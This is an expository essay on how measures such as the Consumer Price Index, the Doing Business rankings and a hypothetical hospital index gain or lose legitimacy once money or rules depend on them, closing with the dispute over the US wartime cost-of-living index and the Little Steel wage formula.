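# Legitimacy of Measurement Instruments in Bargaining and Rule-Making

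## What makes a measurement legitimate?

A measurement instrument is a defined procedure that turns observations into a number or a category. Examples include consumer price indexes, formulas for adding up different greenhouse gases, rankings of countries by corruption, and benchmarks that score AI models on a fixed set of tasks. People usually build these instruments to describe something, but governments, unions, companies or treaty negotiators may later use the same figures to share out money, set duties or decide who has broken a promise. People who never cared how statisticians arrived at a figure then have a reason to care, and some of them stop accepting it. A measure's legitimacy is its acceptance, or its claim to acceptance, by the people it binds as a proper basis for decisions.

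### From the cost of living to a number

Most measures of social life are meant to capture something that nobody can observe directly, which specialists in testing call the construct. The cost of living is a familiar example. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats it as the amount a household would have to spend, at today's prices, to reach the standard of living it had in some earlier period. Clean air and free time affect how well a household lives, but neither has a shop price. The Consumer Price Index (CPI) therefore only approximates a cost-of-living index, as the bureau acknowledges in *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of its methods handbook.

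To turn the construct into a number, the Bureau's statisticians have to decide what counts as consumption. They include rent but leave out house purchases, which they treat as investment. They include sales taxes but not income taxes. The index rises if a city cuts its bus subsidy and fares go up, but it doesn't change if the government cuts food assistance for poor families, because the Bureau treats that cut as a fall in income.

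The Bureau also chooses which items to track and whose spending to count. It follows the prices of selected items in more than 200 categories. Its broadest index, the CPI-U, reflects the spending of urban consumers, who make up over 90 percent of the population, but it leaves out farm households and prisoners, among others. A narrower index, the CPI-W, covers urban wage earners and clerical workers, about 30 percent of the population.

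Weights matter because prices do not all move together. The Bureau takes the ratio of each item's current price to its earlier price and averages these ratios, giving more weight to items people spend more on. Suppose two households face the same prices, and over a year health care rises 6 percent while everything else rises 3 percent. For a household that spends 8 percent of its budget on health care, prices rise by 0.08 × 6 + 0.92 × 3 = 3.24 percent. For a household that spends 16 percent, they rise by 3.48 percent.

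Finally, the statisticians need a fixed reference value. For most of its indexes, the Bureau sets the average of 1982–84 equal to 100. An index of 200 in one city and 150 in another means that prices have risen faster in the first city since the base period, though this is easily misread to mean that the first city is more expensive.

The priced basket is a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. Other proxies track their constructs much less closely. The World Bank's Doing Business report scored countries on selected business regulations, and Siems and Nelken (2018), in *Global social indicators and the concept of legitimacy*, describe the scores as proxies for good law that covered only a small proportion of the relevant rules. A country could climb the ranking by amending only the scored laws. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops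 working well once it becomes a target.

### What makes a measure an indicator

Doing Business was an indicator, a narrower category than a measurement instrument. Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012), in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, define an indicator as "a named collection of rank-ordered data" presented as showing how well different units, such as countries or companies, have performed or will perform. Its makers simplify raw data about a complex social phenomenon, which lets others compare the units and judge them against a standard.

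Their example shows how little it takes to turn data into an indicator. A census table of how many people are under 15, between 15 and 64, and 65 or older is not an indicator. It becomes one when someone adds the youngest and oldest groups together, divides the sum by the middle group, calls the result the "dependency ratio" and does the same for other countries. With 20 million children, 15 million older people and 70 million people in between, the ratio is 0.5.

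Much of an indicator's meaning comes from its name. Davis and colleagues argue that naming an indicator asserts that the phenomenon exists and that this number measures it. In the age dependency ratio, for example, a 70-year-old who runs a business counts as a dependant, while a 30-year-old with no income counts as someone to depend on. An indicator's makers can also change its formula while keeping the same name.

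The ordering also matters, because a ranking puts pressure on the units near the bottom to improve on whatever the indicator measures. Davis and colleagues count a red, yellow and green scheme as an indicator because the colours have an order, but they exclude a list that only sorts countries into different types. They describe simplification as "uncertainty absorption", a term from organisation theory. Clerks collect messy data, their superiors tidy it, and the assumptions and doubts are lost as it moves up the organisation, so the number looks most certain to the people who make the biggest decisions. Anyone who evaluates a country by an indicator also takes a position on how countries ought to behave, often without stating it.

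The CPI is a borderline case under this definition. It mostly compares a country with its own past, which Davis and colleagues allow, and whether it is used to judge anyone's performance depends on the reader.

### Describing, bargaining and ruling

A figure can be used in three ways. One is to describe, as when the Labor Department reported that consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in September 2026, a statement that did not cause anyone to owe money.

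In bargaining, a measure informs or settles who gives what. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* lists collective bargaining agreements, rental contracts, alimony and child support among the most common uses of escalation clauses, which adjust payments when prices change. The parties have to choose a specific index. The Bureau publishes thousands of CPIs every month, so a lease that names only "the CPI" risks a dispute, as Crawford and Stewart warn in *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index*. *Ask a Researcher*, from the American public employees' union AFSCME, repeats the Bureau's advice to use the national index, which has a larger sample and is less volatile, but notes that many labor contracts have customarily used an index for one metropolitan area. That choice is also defensible, because a local index is closer to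 what the workers covered by the contract pay.

A measure has a rule use when its value triggers a duty. Each autumn the Social Security Administration, which pays American public pensions, raises benefits to match the CPI-W for July through September, and no official has to decide whether pensioners deserve the increase. The cost-of-living adjustment (COLA) for 2027 is 3.6 percent and goes to more than 75 million people, as CBS News reported in *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* (2026).

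Bargaining and rules overlap somewhat. Two sides negotiate an escalation clause, but once they sign it, the number determines what one must pay the other without further negotiation.

### Accurate for what?

We can judge whether the CPI-W is accurate only once we know what it will be used for. A household belongs to the CPI-W population only if it gets more than half of its income from clerical or wage work and at least one earner had a job for 37 of the past 52 weeks. A retired couple living on Social Security meets neither condition. So an index could perfectly track the prices that urban workers pay and still be the wrong basis for raising that couple's pension.

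Educational testing has the clearest vocabulary for describing what makes a measurement legitimate. Three American professional bodies, including the American Educational Research Association, have jointly published standards since 1966, most recently the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*. In this tradition, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test." Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not show that a school can use it to judge teachers, and whoever proposes that use has to supply evidence for it.

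Testing specialists also distinguish two ways a measure can miss its construct. It can leave out part of the construct, like an anxiety test that records only physical reactions. Or something irrelevant can affect the score, as when a mathematics test has such difficult wording that it partly measures English. Advocates for older Americans see the first problem in the CPI-W. They argue that it gives too little weight to health care, on which older people spend more, and they want Congress to switch to an experimental index for the elderly, the CPI-E.

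The advocates have a good argument that the CPI-E better suits the purpose, but using it would not guarantee a bigger check. The CPI-E rose 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Social Security Administration Formally Announces 3.6% Cost-of-Living Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026), less than the 3.6 percent that pensioners are getting. One quarter is weak evidence about the long run, and health costs have tended to rise faster than prices in general.

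The right way to treat price data can depend on their use. Economists who want to see this month's trend usually remove regular seasonal swings, such as those around the holidays. Governments usually use the unadjusted series to raise payments in line with prices.

### Accepted, or worthy of acceptance

Unlike validity, which concerns evidence, legitimacy concerns acceptance. A measure is legitimate in the factual sense if the people it binds accept it as a proper basis for decisions, and in the normative sense if it deserves that acceptance.

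Siems and Nelken trace the normative question back to Rousseau, who asked what could make one person's power over another legitimate. The political theorist David Beetham gives a modern answer, in which power must follow established rules, both sides must share the beliefs behind those rules, and the weaker side must have consented. The factual question goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who was interested in what people do because they believe an order is legitimate.

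Nelken (2018), in *The Legitimacy of Global Social Indicators*, points out that an indicator might deserve acceptance without having any popular support, and that most of the people affected might accept one that does not deserve it. Compliance is weak evidence of acceptance, because an organisation may comply only because it thinks others expect it to. Psychologists have found that people who see a legal system as legitimate feel obliged to obey it, and that this seems to affect compliance more than fear of punishment does. But Nelken cautions that most of this research concerns police and courts. It is unclear how far the findings apply to statistics.

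The legal theorist Benoît Frydman concludes that indicators are tools of governance and have to pass the test of legitimacy. In a passage that Nelken quotes, he plays devil's advocate and suggests that indicators provide facts, not orders, so only the quality of the science should matter. That argument seems roughly right when a number is only used to describe something, but it is much less convincing when the number determines the size of a pension.

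### Authority, accountability and accuracy

Nelken sorts the debate over that test into three aspects. Authority is the standing that makes people treat a measure as something to act on. It may come from law, from the reputation of experts or from an institution's own use of the measure. The World Bank uses its own indicators, while an advocacy group has to hope that somebody else will use its indicator. Accountability is whether the makers and users of a measure have to answer for it by publishing their methods, giving reasons and letting the people affected challenge the result. Accuracy covers whether the data are right and whether the number represents what it is named for.

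Credit ratings show how far authority can survive without the other two. Many people saw misleading ratings as a main cause of the 2008 financial crash. The agencies survived anyway, and in the United States they successfully defended their mistaken assessments as "opinions". They survived partly because ratings can be self-fulfilling. When an agency downgrades a security, investors sell and the price falls, whether or not the agency had good grounds. The CPI-E is in nearly the opposite position, since it may well fit pensioners' spending better than the CPI-W does but no pension depends on it.

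Improving one aspect of legitimacy does not necessarily improve the others. A conflict of interest damages accountability and probably accuracy too, but even a fair procedure can produce a wrong number. Open challenge corrects errors in science and gives affected people a say in politics. But a government that disputes its place in a ranking indirectly endorses the ranking, and a measure that remains open to dispute forever is useless to anyone who needs a decision. Someone has to decide when the dispute ends, and Nelken leaves open who that should be.

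### Numbers where trust is missing

People hand decisions over to measures even though many judgement calls go into them. The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that officials turn to strict rules of calculation when other people distrust them. Strangers and rivals cannot rely on each other's judgement the way members of a close group can, and a rule gives an official some defence against the charge of favouritism. Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance" for this reason.

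Taxes are his simplest illustration. If a state asked citizens to contribute their fair share, they would all find reasons why their share was small. If it appointed wise experts to tell each person what to pay, people would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. The state is therefore left with a long and tedious tax code. On this view, reliance on numbers is often a sign of weakness. Leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone mislead and that the public should rely on professional judgement. They largely lost, because regulators thought investors needed standard categories.

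Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. For a long time Congress readily approved its projects, since the members who oversaw them wanted projects for their own districts. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. As spending grew, so did opposition from electric utilities and railroads, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition. They sent people to hearings to find flaws in the Corps's calculations.

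The worst fight was between the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which agency got it, but the agencies counted benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade. Afterwards, officials pushed for uniform methods supervised by the Bureau of the Budget, and agencies increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

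This evidence is American and mostly concerns agencies under attack, so it cannot show that distrust is the only reason people turn to numbers. Porter grants that people will use numbers wherever money is involved, with or without distrust. Nelken's survey puts more weight on the prestige of science and a general culture of auditing. But prestige does not explain the Kings River dispute very well. Both sides had engineers and calculations, which settled nothing while each agency could choose its own method.

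If Porter is right, parties to a dispute often turn to a measure because they do not trust each other's judgement, so they have good reason to search the measure for hidden judgements. They will usually find some, as the Corps' opponents did in the assumed interest rate and in the failure to account for what time of day people use electricity.

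## Why do accepted measures become disputed once something depends on them?

The Corps of Engineers' opponents looked for hidden judgements because dams and money depended on the answer. Most readers of a published statistic have no such reason to look, so a measure can go unchallenged for years even if its makers could easily have built it differently.

### A hospital index with money attached

Suppose a health ministry scores three hospitals from 0 to 100 on speed (how soon emergency patients see a doctor) and care (how well patients recover), then averages the two scores. The ministry could defend weighting them equally or putting 60 percent of the weight on speed, since delays harm some patients and poor treatment harms others.

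| Hospital | Speed | Care | Score, equal weights | Score, 60% on speed | Payment, equal weights | Payment, 60% on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 70 | 80 | 82 | $20m | $22m |
| South | 60 | 80 | 70 | 68 | $10m | $8m |
| East | 50 | 60 | 55 | 54 | $0 | $0 |

While the ministry only publishes a ranking, the choice of weights hardly matters, because the hospitals finish in the same order either way. Then the ministry starts to pay hospitals $1 million for every point above 60. It spends $30 million under both weightings, but the heavier weight on speed moves $2 million from South to North. South loses a fifth of what it would have received under equal weights, so it now has a good reason to hire someone to argue for them.

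Suppose South loses the argument. The speed score counts waiting time only from the hospital door, so South's managers tell ambulance crews to wait outside with their patients until a doctor is nearly free. South's speed score rises from 60 to 75, and its total rises from 68 to 77. Patients wait as long as before and the ranking is still the same, but the ministry now pays South $17 million instead of $8 million. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) uses the same ambulance example to show how waiting-time targets go wrong. It adds that a target for the number of operations encourages surgeons to do many simple ones rather than a single long one.

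In cases like this, some people would blame the ministry for basing payments on the index, others the weights, and others the way managers responded.

### Blaming the use

According to the wrong-use explanation, the index was sound, but the ministry used it for a purpose it could not serve. *Notes on Targeting* comes close to this view. It concedes that such targets have a poor record, but says we should still record the figures behind them and use those figures intelligently to look for poor performance.

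Designers sometimes defend their own measures by stressing their limits. The economist Amartya Sen advised on the Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme calculates by averaging a country's scores for health, education and income. Davis and colleagues recount that Sen called it a "deliberately constructed crude measure" and warned people not to read more into it than was there. The human rights scholars AnnJanette Rosga and Margaret Satterthwaite make a similar point about indicators in general. They think indicators "are tools like any other" and that powerful people can misuse any tool (quoted in Ellis and Edmonds, 2023, *Coming to terms with the SDGs*).

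The best argument for this view is that an error too small to change a ranking can still matter once money depends on the score. Suppose each hospital's score could be wrong by two points in either direction. North leads South by at least 10 points, so the ranking is safe, but a two-point error now costs a hospital $2 million. The statisticians were as careful as before, but once the ministry attached money to their work, it needed more precision than the index had ever had.

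Producers often invite the wider use, and those that do can't use this defence to put all the blame on careless users. The World Bank promoted Doing Business, its index of business regulation, through press conferences, road shows and workshops. It also used five of the index's ten indicators as guideposts when it scored countries for aid.

### Choices that were there from the start

Critics such as the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, one of Davis's co-authors, doubt that there was ever a neutral index to misuse. In the hospital example, equal weights commit the ministry to valuing a point of speed as much as a point of care. Readers overlooked this because nothing depended on the index. According to the built-in-choice explanation, the payment exposes a value judgement that the designers had already made.

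Doing Business contained several such judgements. Davis and colleagues say it rests on the assumptions that formal law matters more than informal practice and that a procedure is automatically better if it is fast, cheap and simple. Its staff also relied on elite local lawyers to report what small and medium-sized firms had to go through. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, whose work helped inspire the project, had simulated new firms in Lima because he didn't trust lawyers to know this.

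One component, Employing Workers, measured how easily a firm could hire and fire people. Trade unions, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and several members of the US Congress campaigned against it. They argued that it favoured deregulation and that lenders were using it to push developing countries to dismantle worker protections. In April 2009 the Bank agreed to stop using the indicator in its aid scores, to give better marks to some protections that fitted ILO conventions, and to consult outsiders on a replacement.

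This is decent evidence for the built-in-choice explanation, because the campaigners' main complaint did not depend on anyone having cheated, and the Bank changed the measure's scoring as well as its use. But the Bank agreed to both changes at once, so we can't tell whether ending the measure's use in aid scores would have been enough. We also can't use the explanation to predict which measures will be disputed, because every measure contains choices and most never cause a dispute.

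### People learn to move the number

According to the gaming explanation, the damage comes later, after people have had time to respond. Its best-known version began as a joke about central banking, according to the economist Charles Goodhart's own account in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Each looked for a monetary aggregate (a total of cash and certain bank deposits) that had moved steadily with national income, then set a target for its growth.

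By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it for control. This usually happens because people change their behaviour in response to the new control. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, for instance, banks and their customers can switch to a kind the restriction does not cover. Goodhart adds that the authorities may overlook manipulation because they too want to report that they met the target.

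Goodhart admits that the remark rested on limited observation. The oil shock of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. That comparison supports the remark, but each bank had picked the aggregate with the steadiest record, and a series chosen for an unusually steady past tends to be less steady later even if nobody interferes with it.

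The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, set out two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). The first is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator. The second is that such use makes the indicator more likely to corrupt the activity it is supposed to monitor.

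A school experiment in Texarkana illustrates both laws. The schools paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and the amount depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the lessons got worse too.

In Campbell's police example, some American departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also improve it by rewarding a burglar who confessed to other unsolved burglaries. Someone caught in the act might then get a lighter sentence by confessing to more crimes, possibly including some he had not committed.

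Changing how performance is measured often replaces one distortion with another. When Soviet planners judged nail factories by the weight of their output, managers made the largest nails, and when planners switched to counting nails, managers made the smallest. Staff at an American employment office rushed interviews when they were rated by the number of cases they handled, while staff at an office that rated them by the number of people they placed concentrated on the easiest clients.

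Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), gave the version that people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This covers any measure that anybody turns into a goal, so it is a much broader claim than Goodhart's earlier remark, which was about statistical relationships that governments used for control.

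Campbell's law probably claims too much. Campbell called his own evidence mostly anecdotal and limited his laws to the United States, although he suspected from the Soviet cases that the problem was universal. He also noted that the US census and cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion. Politicians had made little use of the census until recently, which could explain its immunity. That explanation doesn't fit the cost-of-living index, which was already a regular part of government decisions.

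The cost-of-living index is hard to game, probably because the people who gain from a higher index can do very little to raise it. A teacher can raise test scores by coaching pupils, and a police officer can lower recorded crime by losing a complaint, but a pensioner can't raise the price of bread across the country. To game a measure, people need both a stake in it and some control over it. They can dispute it without that control, as American unions did during the Second World War when they attacked the cost-of-living index after the government used it to hold down wages.

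### What should repair the measure?

The explanations lead to different advice, which makes it possible to test them against real cases.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Repair that should work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong use | The measure still does its old job well, and the dispute starts with the new use | Go back to the old use |
| Built-in choice | People object to definitions or weights even when they accept the data | Open the choices to debate and agree on them |
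| Gaming | The measure drifts away from independent evidence about the construct | Change the incentives, or measure something harder to manipulate |

Those who think the hospital index is being used for the wrong purpose would stop the payments and keep publishing the ranking. Those who blame the choice built into the index would ask the hospitals and their patients to decide how much speed matters. Those who blame gaming would start timing when an ambulance arrives, and perhaps send inspectors to check.

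Some of these tests only weakly distinguish between the explanations. Ending the payments would also end South's reason to keep ambulances waiting, so a recovery after the measure returns to its old use would fit the gaming explanation just as well. Ending them would also quiet the argument about weights without settling it. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know whether objections began before anyone changed their behaviour, and whether the figures diverged from other evidence.

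People's stated objections are not a reliable guide either. Ellis and Edmonds warn that when a decision depends heavily on scientific advice, political opponents tend to argue their disagreement as a dispute about the science. South's managers would probably criticize the weight on speed as bad statistics before admitting that it cost them $2 million.

Opening the choices to debate, as advised, did not settle them at a 2013 meeting in Vienna. A UN agency had invited about 20 specialists to propose ways to measure justice and security for the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that the UN adopted in 2015. Desai and Schomerus (2017), in *‘There Was A Third Man . . . ’*, describe the meeting from the inside. Over two days the participants discussed dozens of possible indicators, from police officers per 100,000 people to the number of human rights treaties a country had ratified. They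 chose none of them, and their final document was a revised version of the invitation. A few months later, several of them met again in New York to discuss the same questions for a different agency.

Desai and Schomerus think the participants put off decisions partly to secure a role in later work, such as building up countries' statistical capacity. They are recalling one meeting about unusually vague concepts, so their account doesn't show that debate always fails. But an open debate can leave everyone without a measure, even when a government needs one to pay hospitals next month.

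Remedies for gaming did somewhat better in Campbell's examples. An outside evaluator exposed the Texarkana contractors, and a teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle. Campbell also suggested using several imperfect indicators together, but he acknowledged that he was assuming this would help and that at least one earlier writer doubted it.

### When the formula ages

A measure can also fail because circumstances change, without any misuse, hidden choice or gaming. Suppose a law fixes the hospital formula, and ten years later hospitals treat most minor injuries by video. The patients who still come to the emergency department are sicker and take longer to see, so speed scores fall even though no hospital's service has got worse.

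The general reason, according to Steele (1999) in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, is that even a genuine statistical regularity depends heavily on the institutions operating when the data were collected. Statisticians can revise an index that people use only for information. But once a law or contract contains the formula, every revision redistributes money, and whoever gains from the old version has a reason to block the new one. Farm trade negotiators created this problem for themselves when they froze a reference price.

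### When the producer needs the people it measures

A measure's producer can also become less independent. Credit rating agencies take fees from the clients they rate. Ellis and Edmonds point out that experts on international bodies may depend professionally on the states that appoint them. World Bank staff altered some countries' Doing Business rankings.

An earlier case at the UN involved no money. In 1991 the Human Development Report, which contains the HDI, ranked countries by human freedom, using data that a single scholar had developed. Davis and colleagues report that developing countries protested against a UN body adopting one person's or one society's idea of freedom, and objected especially to the inclusion of freedom of homosexual activity. The report's staff replaced the ranking with an index that gave averages for groups of countries. They dropped the index after a year because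 the political reaction seemed to put the whole report at risk.

The governments that objected were members of the organisation that published the ranking, so its staff could not treat them as ordinary critics. This complicates the advice to open the choices behind a measure to debate, because doing so may give the strongest parties another way to pressure its producer. The UN Development Programme's board tried to manage this problem in 2011, after more than 40 countries had commented on the Human Development Report's indicators at a meeting of national statisticians. The board welcomed more consultation with governments and statisticians but insisted that the report remain editorially independent.

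### Can a rule make a measure more acceptable?

Putting a measure into a rule can help the measure as well as damage it. The French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières argued that quantifying something means first agreeing on conventions and then measuring. Nobody can count the unemployed, for example, until someone has decided whether a person who worked for two hours last week had a job. On this view, a convention gives people a common object to argue about, which they need even if another definition would have worked equally well.

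Rules can also build trust, as they did for the distrusted officials Porter describes. Ellis and Edmonds add that procedural rules can help people take part in decisions that affect them and defend their interests.

Measures seem to become more accepted with use. Davis and colleagues studied coverage of four prominent indicators in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist*. In the first year or two, journalists discussed the indicator itself, but a few years later they mostly reported its results as facts about a country. The Human Development Index (HDI) gave equal weight to health, education and income in 1990 and still did when Davis and colleagues wrote in 2012, although its compilers had changed how they measured the components. But journalists lose nothing when a country's score falls, and the HDI's effects on policy were mostly indirect, so this evidence shows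 only that a convention can last when little money depends on it.

The hospital example suggests when a shared convention might last with money involved. Suppose a long dispute over the weights would cost each hospital $3 million. South would gain only $2 million from equal weights, so it does better to accept the weighting it dislikes. If the ministry instead pays $5 million per point, the same change is worth $10 million to South, and a dispute starts to look worthwhile. A shared convention is stable as long as the parties lose less from an unfavourable formula than they would from fighting over it. Choosing the formula before they know whom it will favour also helps, whereas a party that expects to lose every year has much less reason to accept it.

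People can also agree on a formula without settling the question it was meant to answer. UN human rights monitoring bodies used to assess governments somewhat as a court would. Many people thought this approach too subjective, so the UN turned to indicators. But the share of women with a university qualification does not show whether a government has tried hard enough to educate women. Someone still has to judge that, and Rosga and Satterthwaite conclude that indicators at best relocated the dispute over the monitors' authority.

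The Texarkana contractors defended themselves with the convention argument. They said the schools had agreed to define success as higher scores on one particular test, and the scores had gone up. Campbell reports that people generally regarded the episode as a scandal anyway. The schools had hired the contractors to teach, and the contract used the test only to measure their success.

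## What happened when a cost-of-living index was used to cap wages?

American unions turned against their government's cost-of-living index during the Second World War. Their researchers had begun advising on it in 1940, but by 1944 union leaders were trying to discredit it. In 1948, the car workers' union wrote the index into a contract with General Motors. Workers could do almost nothing to move the index, so the dispute is a good test of whether a measure can lose its standing through misuse or the choices built into it, without much gaming.

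### What the index measured

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had published the index since 1919 and issued a revised version in 1940. *The Consumers' Price Index* (Lehman, 1949), a memorandum for a committee of Congress, explains how it worked. In 1934–36 the Bureau had surveyed about 14,500 city families of wage earners and lower-paid clerical workers. American families bought more than 1,400 goods and services, and the Bureau picked fewer than 200 to represent the rest. For example, it used the price of fresh milk to represent the price of buttermilk as well.

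The index compares the cost of the same basket at two dates:

Index = 100 × (Σ pₜq₀) ÷ (Σ p₀q₀)

Here q₀ is the quantity of an item that families bought in the base period, p₀ is its price then, pₜ is its price now, and Σ means the sum over all items. The quantities stay fixed, so only price changes can move the index. It goes up if landlords across a city raise their rents, but not if a family moves to a shipyard town where rents are twice as high.

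The war made it hard to keep pricing the same basket. By the end of 1942 the Bureau had dropped cars, refrigerators and washing machines because shops no longer had them. When a box of corn flakes shrank from 8 ounces to 6 at the same price, the Bureau recorded a price rise, but it had no equally simple way to account for a shirt that wore out sooner.

### The 15 percent cap

Officials had used the Bureau's figures in the First World War to check that wages kept up with prices, but in the Second World War they used the index to hold wages down. The change came in July 1942, when the National War Labor Board, which included public, employer and union members, settled a dispute at four steelmakers known as Little Steel. The union wanted a raise equal to the increase in living costs since its last contract. The Board refused because it feared that wage and price increases would keep driving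 each other up.

The National War Labor Board's *Wartime Relationship of Wages to the Cost of Living* (1945) gives the terms of what became the Little Steel formula. The index had risen by about 15 percent between January 1941 and May 1942. If a group of workers had received less than that in general raises since January 1941, the Board would allow the difference. Workers who had received 9 percent could get another 6, and those who had received 15 could get no more. The Board made exceptions for very low pay and for unequal pay, but from October 1942 it applied the cap to all industries.

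The cap stayed at 15 percent as the index kept rising. The Board had assumed that the government would soon halt price increases, and its chairman, William H. Davis, wanted to be able to prove that prices had stopped rising. He wrote to the Bureau that he needed "an official index which is not open to serious question." Unions had given up the right to strike during the war, so disputing the index was one of their few remaining ways to seek a general raise.

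### From advice to attack

The Bureau's relations with unions had started well. *Isador Lubin*, a chapter by Goldberg and Moye in the Bureau's official history, describes annual meetings between Bureau staff and union research directors, starting in June 1940. Lazare Teper of the garment workers' union suggested that the Bureau tell the public that its index understated price rises when quality fell, so that unions and employers could allow for this in negotiations. In April 1942 the Bureau published a pamphlet listing costs the index could not cover, such as long commutes to war jobs and keeping a family at home while the wage earner worked in another city.

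Unions had also begun to collect prices themselves, and by late 1942 their surveys were getting a lot of publicity. In Detroit the union's figures differed substantially from the Bureau's until Bureau staff explained their methods and the union ran a new survey using them. The gap then almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the Bureau's agents were recording prices properly, but not that they were pricing the right things, because the union had adopted the Bureau's definitions along with its methods.

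By June 1943 the index was 24 percent above its January 1941 level, and the research directors changed their argument, now questioning whether the index should be used to set wages at all. They asked for studies of what workers spent and what a decent standard of living would cost, and they wanted the Bureau to announce the index's shortcomings. A. Ford Hinrichs, the Bureau's acting head, thought that an index with shortcomings serious enough to undermine the wage policy should be scrapped or improved, and he told them, "Our job is to make it better so that nobody else will scrap it."

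Hinrichs asked for an outside review, and the American Statistical Association appointed a committee under the economist Frederick Mills. The committee reported in October 1943 that the index was, within its limits, a trustworthy measure of changes in consumer prices. It found that many of the doubts about the index came from attempts to use it uncritically for purposes it was not suited to.

The Mills Committee examined wage setting among other uses of the index. It pointed out that the index was an average for large cities across the country, while costs moved differently in coal towns and textile towns. Food prices had risen sharply, which hurt poorer families most because they spent a larger share of their income on food. To match wages to workers' actual living costs, a government would need separate indexes for different areas, industries and income levels. Davis welcomed the report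 as support for the stabilization program, although it also gave the unions an argument.

### Four figures for one war

President Roosevelt hoped that a committee of employers, unions and officials, chaired by Davis, could settle the matter. In January 1944 its two labor members, George Meany of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and R. J. Thomas of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), published their own estimate, which put the rise in living costs at almost twice the official figure. Davis then asked three economists, led by Wesley Mitchell, for an independent opinion.

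| Estimate | Period | Rise | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | January 1941 to December 1943 | 23.5% | Prices of the items on its list, in large cities |
| Meany and Thomas | January 1941 to December 1943 | At least 43.5% | Also lower quality, vanished cheap goods, restaurant meals, room rents and moving costs |
| Mitchell Committee | January 1941 to December 1943 | 3 to 4 points above the Bureau's figure | Also hidden price rises, mainly from lower quality |
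| Davis, as committee chairman | January 1941 to September 1944 | About 30% | The Bureau's 25.5%, plus 3 to 4 points for hidden rises and half a point for small cities |

Davis's total covers nine more months than the others, so it does not mean he split the difference with the unions. For the period Meany and Thomas studied, the economists accepted at most 4 of the 20 points in dispute.

Some of the disagreement was about facts. Meany and Thomas objected that the Bureau didn't price restaurant meals and assumed that their prices moved with food prices in shops. Lehman reports that reviewers checked the available evidence and found that the two had risen at about the same rate. The assumption was reasonable to criticize, but it explained very little of the gap.

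Goods that disappeared from shops were harder to account for. Suppose a shop sold a plain shirt for $1 and a better one for $2, then stopped stocking the plain one. According to a history of the index by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its staff would compare the $2 shirt with the earlier average of $1.50 and record a rise of 33 percent. Someone who had always bought the plain shirt now had to pay 100 percent more. If the better shirt reached the shop only after the plain one had gone, the Bureau would record the full 100 percent. Its rule was defensible for the average customer, but poorer customers faced larger price rises than the average.

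Price surveys could not settle whether the index should count moving costs. The Bureau held that the index measured the price of a fixed way of living, and that a family who moved for a war job had changed its way of living. The Mitchell Committee agreed. This argument was unlikely to persuade a worker who had to pay more rent because he had moved to a crowded city to build tanks. Meany replied that if the index covered only retail prices, unions had "no particular interest" in it, and he invited the Bureau to help build one that measured the cost of living.

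In June 1944, shortly before the Mitchell report came out, Meany attacked the Bureau at its annual meeting with the unions. He said that the government had failed to hold down living costs and had decided to hold down the index instead, and that the Bureau had gone along with this. He called it "no longer a free agency of statistical research." The Mitchell Committee, however, found that the Bureau had done a competent job in very difficult conditions. Frances Perkins, the Secretary of Labor, ended the annual meetings.

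### A second measure in the same dispute

The government kept the Little Steel formula in February 1945. The War Labor Board's public members accepted Davis's corrections and calculated that living costs had risen 29.5 percent between January 1941 and October 1944. Whether wages had kept up with that rise depended on which measure of wages the Board used, and it had several to choose from.

Scheduled wage rates, which the formula controlled most directly, had risen only 19.7 percent. By that measure, an hour's pay bought almost 8 percent less than before the war. But average hourly earnings, excluding overtime and adjusted for workers' moves into better-paid war industries, had risen 36.7 percent, a gain of more than 5 percent in purchasing power. These earnings included promotions, merit raises and extra pay for night shifts. The public members chose them as the best measure of wartime pay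 and concluded that workers' real hourly wages were slightly higher than in January 1941.

Their choice to use earnings was reasonable, since people live on what they earn and not on a schedule of wage rates. But a worker who earned more by moving to the night shift hadn't received a raise in the usual sense. The National War Labor Board members also conceded that the average understated the burden on the lowest-paid workers, and that earnings might fall once employers no longer had to compete for labor. If Meany and Thomas's estimate of a 43.5 percent rise in living costs had been right, real wages would have fallen even by the more generous wage figure.

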